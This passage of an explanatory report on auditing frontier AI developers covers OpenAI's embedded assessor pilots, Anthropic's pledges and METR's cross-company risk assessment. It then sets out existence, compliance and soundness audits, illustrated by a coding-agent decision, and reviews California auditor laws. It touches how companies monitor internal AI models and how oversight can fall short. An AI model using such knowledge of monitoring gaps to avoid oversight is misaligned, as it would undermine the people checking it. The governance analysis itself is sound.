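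OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like", but it will see material that outside evaluators have not generally had, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

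The four-month pilots are an improvement on what came before. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. But the critics are right that OpenAI promised employee-like access and has not delivered it.

Anthropic made its pledge first, and thezvi describes it as covering employee-level access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish their key findings free of the company's editorial control, according to Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*. But by the end of November 2026, Anthropic appears not to have published terms showing what its embedded evaluators may see, whom they may interview or what they may publish.

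The outside review Anthropic has allowed so far is more limited. Outsiders have reviewed parts of its Risk Reports. It also took part, with Google, Meta and OpenAI, in an assessment that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. The assessment covered companies rather than single models and did not depend on release dates, so it could include models that are never released.

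### Three kinds of audit

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work. "Verify" can mean at least three things, and a company can pass one kind of audit while failing another. Record 27, the software company's decision on its coding agent, shows the difference.

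| Audit | Question | Evidence the auditor needs | Result for record 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the company have a procedure? | The written rules | Yes: a council of five, with four votes needed |
| Compliance | Did people follow it? | Decision records and audit logs | Not in August, when a new model ran without a fresh decision |
| Soundness | Was the decision reasonable, given what people knew? | Test data, the model, and somebody able to judge both | Mostly, but the council wrongly treated restoring a page as undoing the harm |

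SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish their frameworks, so anyone can do much of an existence audit of them online. This is the easiest audit to pass, but it has some value, since the comparison of the six developers' frameworks relied on such documents.

A compliance audit needs access to records. SB 53 makes compliance a legal duty but does not assign anyone to check it. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects Illinois's annual auditors to act like accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. If they do, the audits should help. Anthropic already commissions a yearly review of this kind. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors at OpenAI is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. One of them may learn a lot about how a model behaved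 in training without asking who approved the training run.

Soundness is the hardest to audit, because the auditor has to understand the tests as well as the people who ran them do. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports assess soundness. Apollo and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's evidence, which is part of soundness. In its planned follow-up, Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions, which would bring it closer to judging the decisions themselves.

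A single auditor may not be able to do all three, and any auditor chosen by the company depends on its goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with developers so that they will be invited back. Even auditors who are not paid face that pressure. California has passed two laws that deal with part of the problem. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom's panel would go further, with licences that the state can revoke and perhaps state officials who assign auditors to companies.

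An auditor's findings also need to have consequences. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US Congress and supported by OpenAI, would embed outside evaluators in AI developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A company could be required to answer each finding in writing before its next release, as the NRC answers a dissenting employee, or to stop using a model until it has fixed the fault. Under the agreements at OpenAI, an assessor that finds a dangerous fault can report it, complain to the board's committee and, within limits, publish it, but the company still decides whether to stop using the model.
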